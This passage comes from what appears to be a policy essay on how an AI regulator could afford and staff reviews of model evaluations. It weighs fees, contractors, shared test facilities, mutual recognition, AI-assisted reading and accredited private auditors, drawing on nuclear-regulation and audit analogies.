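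If ten developers each released four models a year, with three important evaluations per model, the regulator would have 120 evaluations to review. At 100 days of work each, the reviews would occupy about 55 people full-time and cost up to $24 million a year. The NRC's contract for its research centre was worth a similar amount each year from 2007. A regulator could need fewer staff and less money if it approved methods that apply to several models and reran evaluations only when results were near a threshold.

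### Ways to close the gap

**Fees.** Developers could pay for their own reviews, as reactor companies do. The EU already charges very large online platforms the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. An hourly fee also gives developers a reason to submit clear evidence, because a confusing submission takes longer to review. But small developers may struggle to pay, and a regulator that depends on fees may face pressure to please the companies it reviews. A levy based on revenue avoids overcharging small companies, and it means the regulator's income doesn't depend on any one review.

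**A permanent contractor.** The research centre in Texas gave the NRC an expert team for decades. A similar centre for an AI regulator could pay more and hire faster than a government department can. The arrangement works only with steady funding, and the Texas centre's contracts shrank from $25 million a year to $3.5 million as the project it served wound down. An AI centre would also have to turn down work from developers, a large sacrifice for organisations that specialise in testing AI.

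**Shared test facilities** spread the cost of expensive equipment. Taylor planned to trade results from the NRC's university test rigs for data from Japan and France. He noted that two of the rigs might need changes to protect Westinghouse's and General Electric's designs. Several governments could share a practice network in the same way. But the more people who can use it, the more likely its tasks are to leak, and a fault in the network would affect every participating country's results.

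**Recognizing another country's review** avoids repeating work. In September 2025 the UK and US governments agreed to use each other's reactor safety checks, hoping to cut licensing from three or four years to about two. For AI, the EU could accept UK AISI's test results and focus its own review on elicitation. It would need the underlying records, which UK AISI may have promised to keep confidential. It would also need to confirm that it and the UK mean the same thing by the threshold.

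**AI assistance** saves the most time when there are more records than people can read. In the invented example, reading all 1,000 transcripts once would take one person 222 working days and cost about $400,000, so a regulator would want AI tools to do most of the reading. It would still need people to check the tools and enough computing power to run them. If the developer supplies that computing power free, as OpenAI did for METR, the developer can decide how much the reviewers get. A public regulator should have its own budget for computing, and should use a model from another company where confidentiality rules allow.

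### Public reviewers or private auditors

The last option is to let private auditors do the work and have a public body accredit them. Private firms can hire quickly, work for several regulators and grow as the number of models grows.

The main objection is that auditors depend on whoever pays them. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The United States then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, though they did not choose all of them at random.

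There is experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. A chimney measurement is also easier to repeat than an assessment of an AI model.

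An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it assesses. METR takes no money from OpenAI for its assessments, but it says its work relies on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls when drafting and redacting the report. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

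A public reviewer has that legal backing and does not need the developer's business. Its staff can also compare several companies' confidential evidence, which an auditor working for one company usually cannot. But its capacity to do reviews depends on politics. The NRC lost its Yucca Mountain team because a new administration opposed the project, even though the technical questions remained open. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' pay, and a developer may hire reviewers it meets during a review.

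A mixed system would deal with most of these objections. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, the regulator would assign auditors and pay them from the fund, and a small public team would repeat a random selection of the auditors' work. Private auditors could do most of the document reviews and record audits, which are easy to check afterwards. The public team should still make the decision about the threshold, run the most sensitive tests, and have enough engineers to try its own elicitation, because a regulator that has never run an evaluation will struggle to judge an audit.
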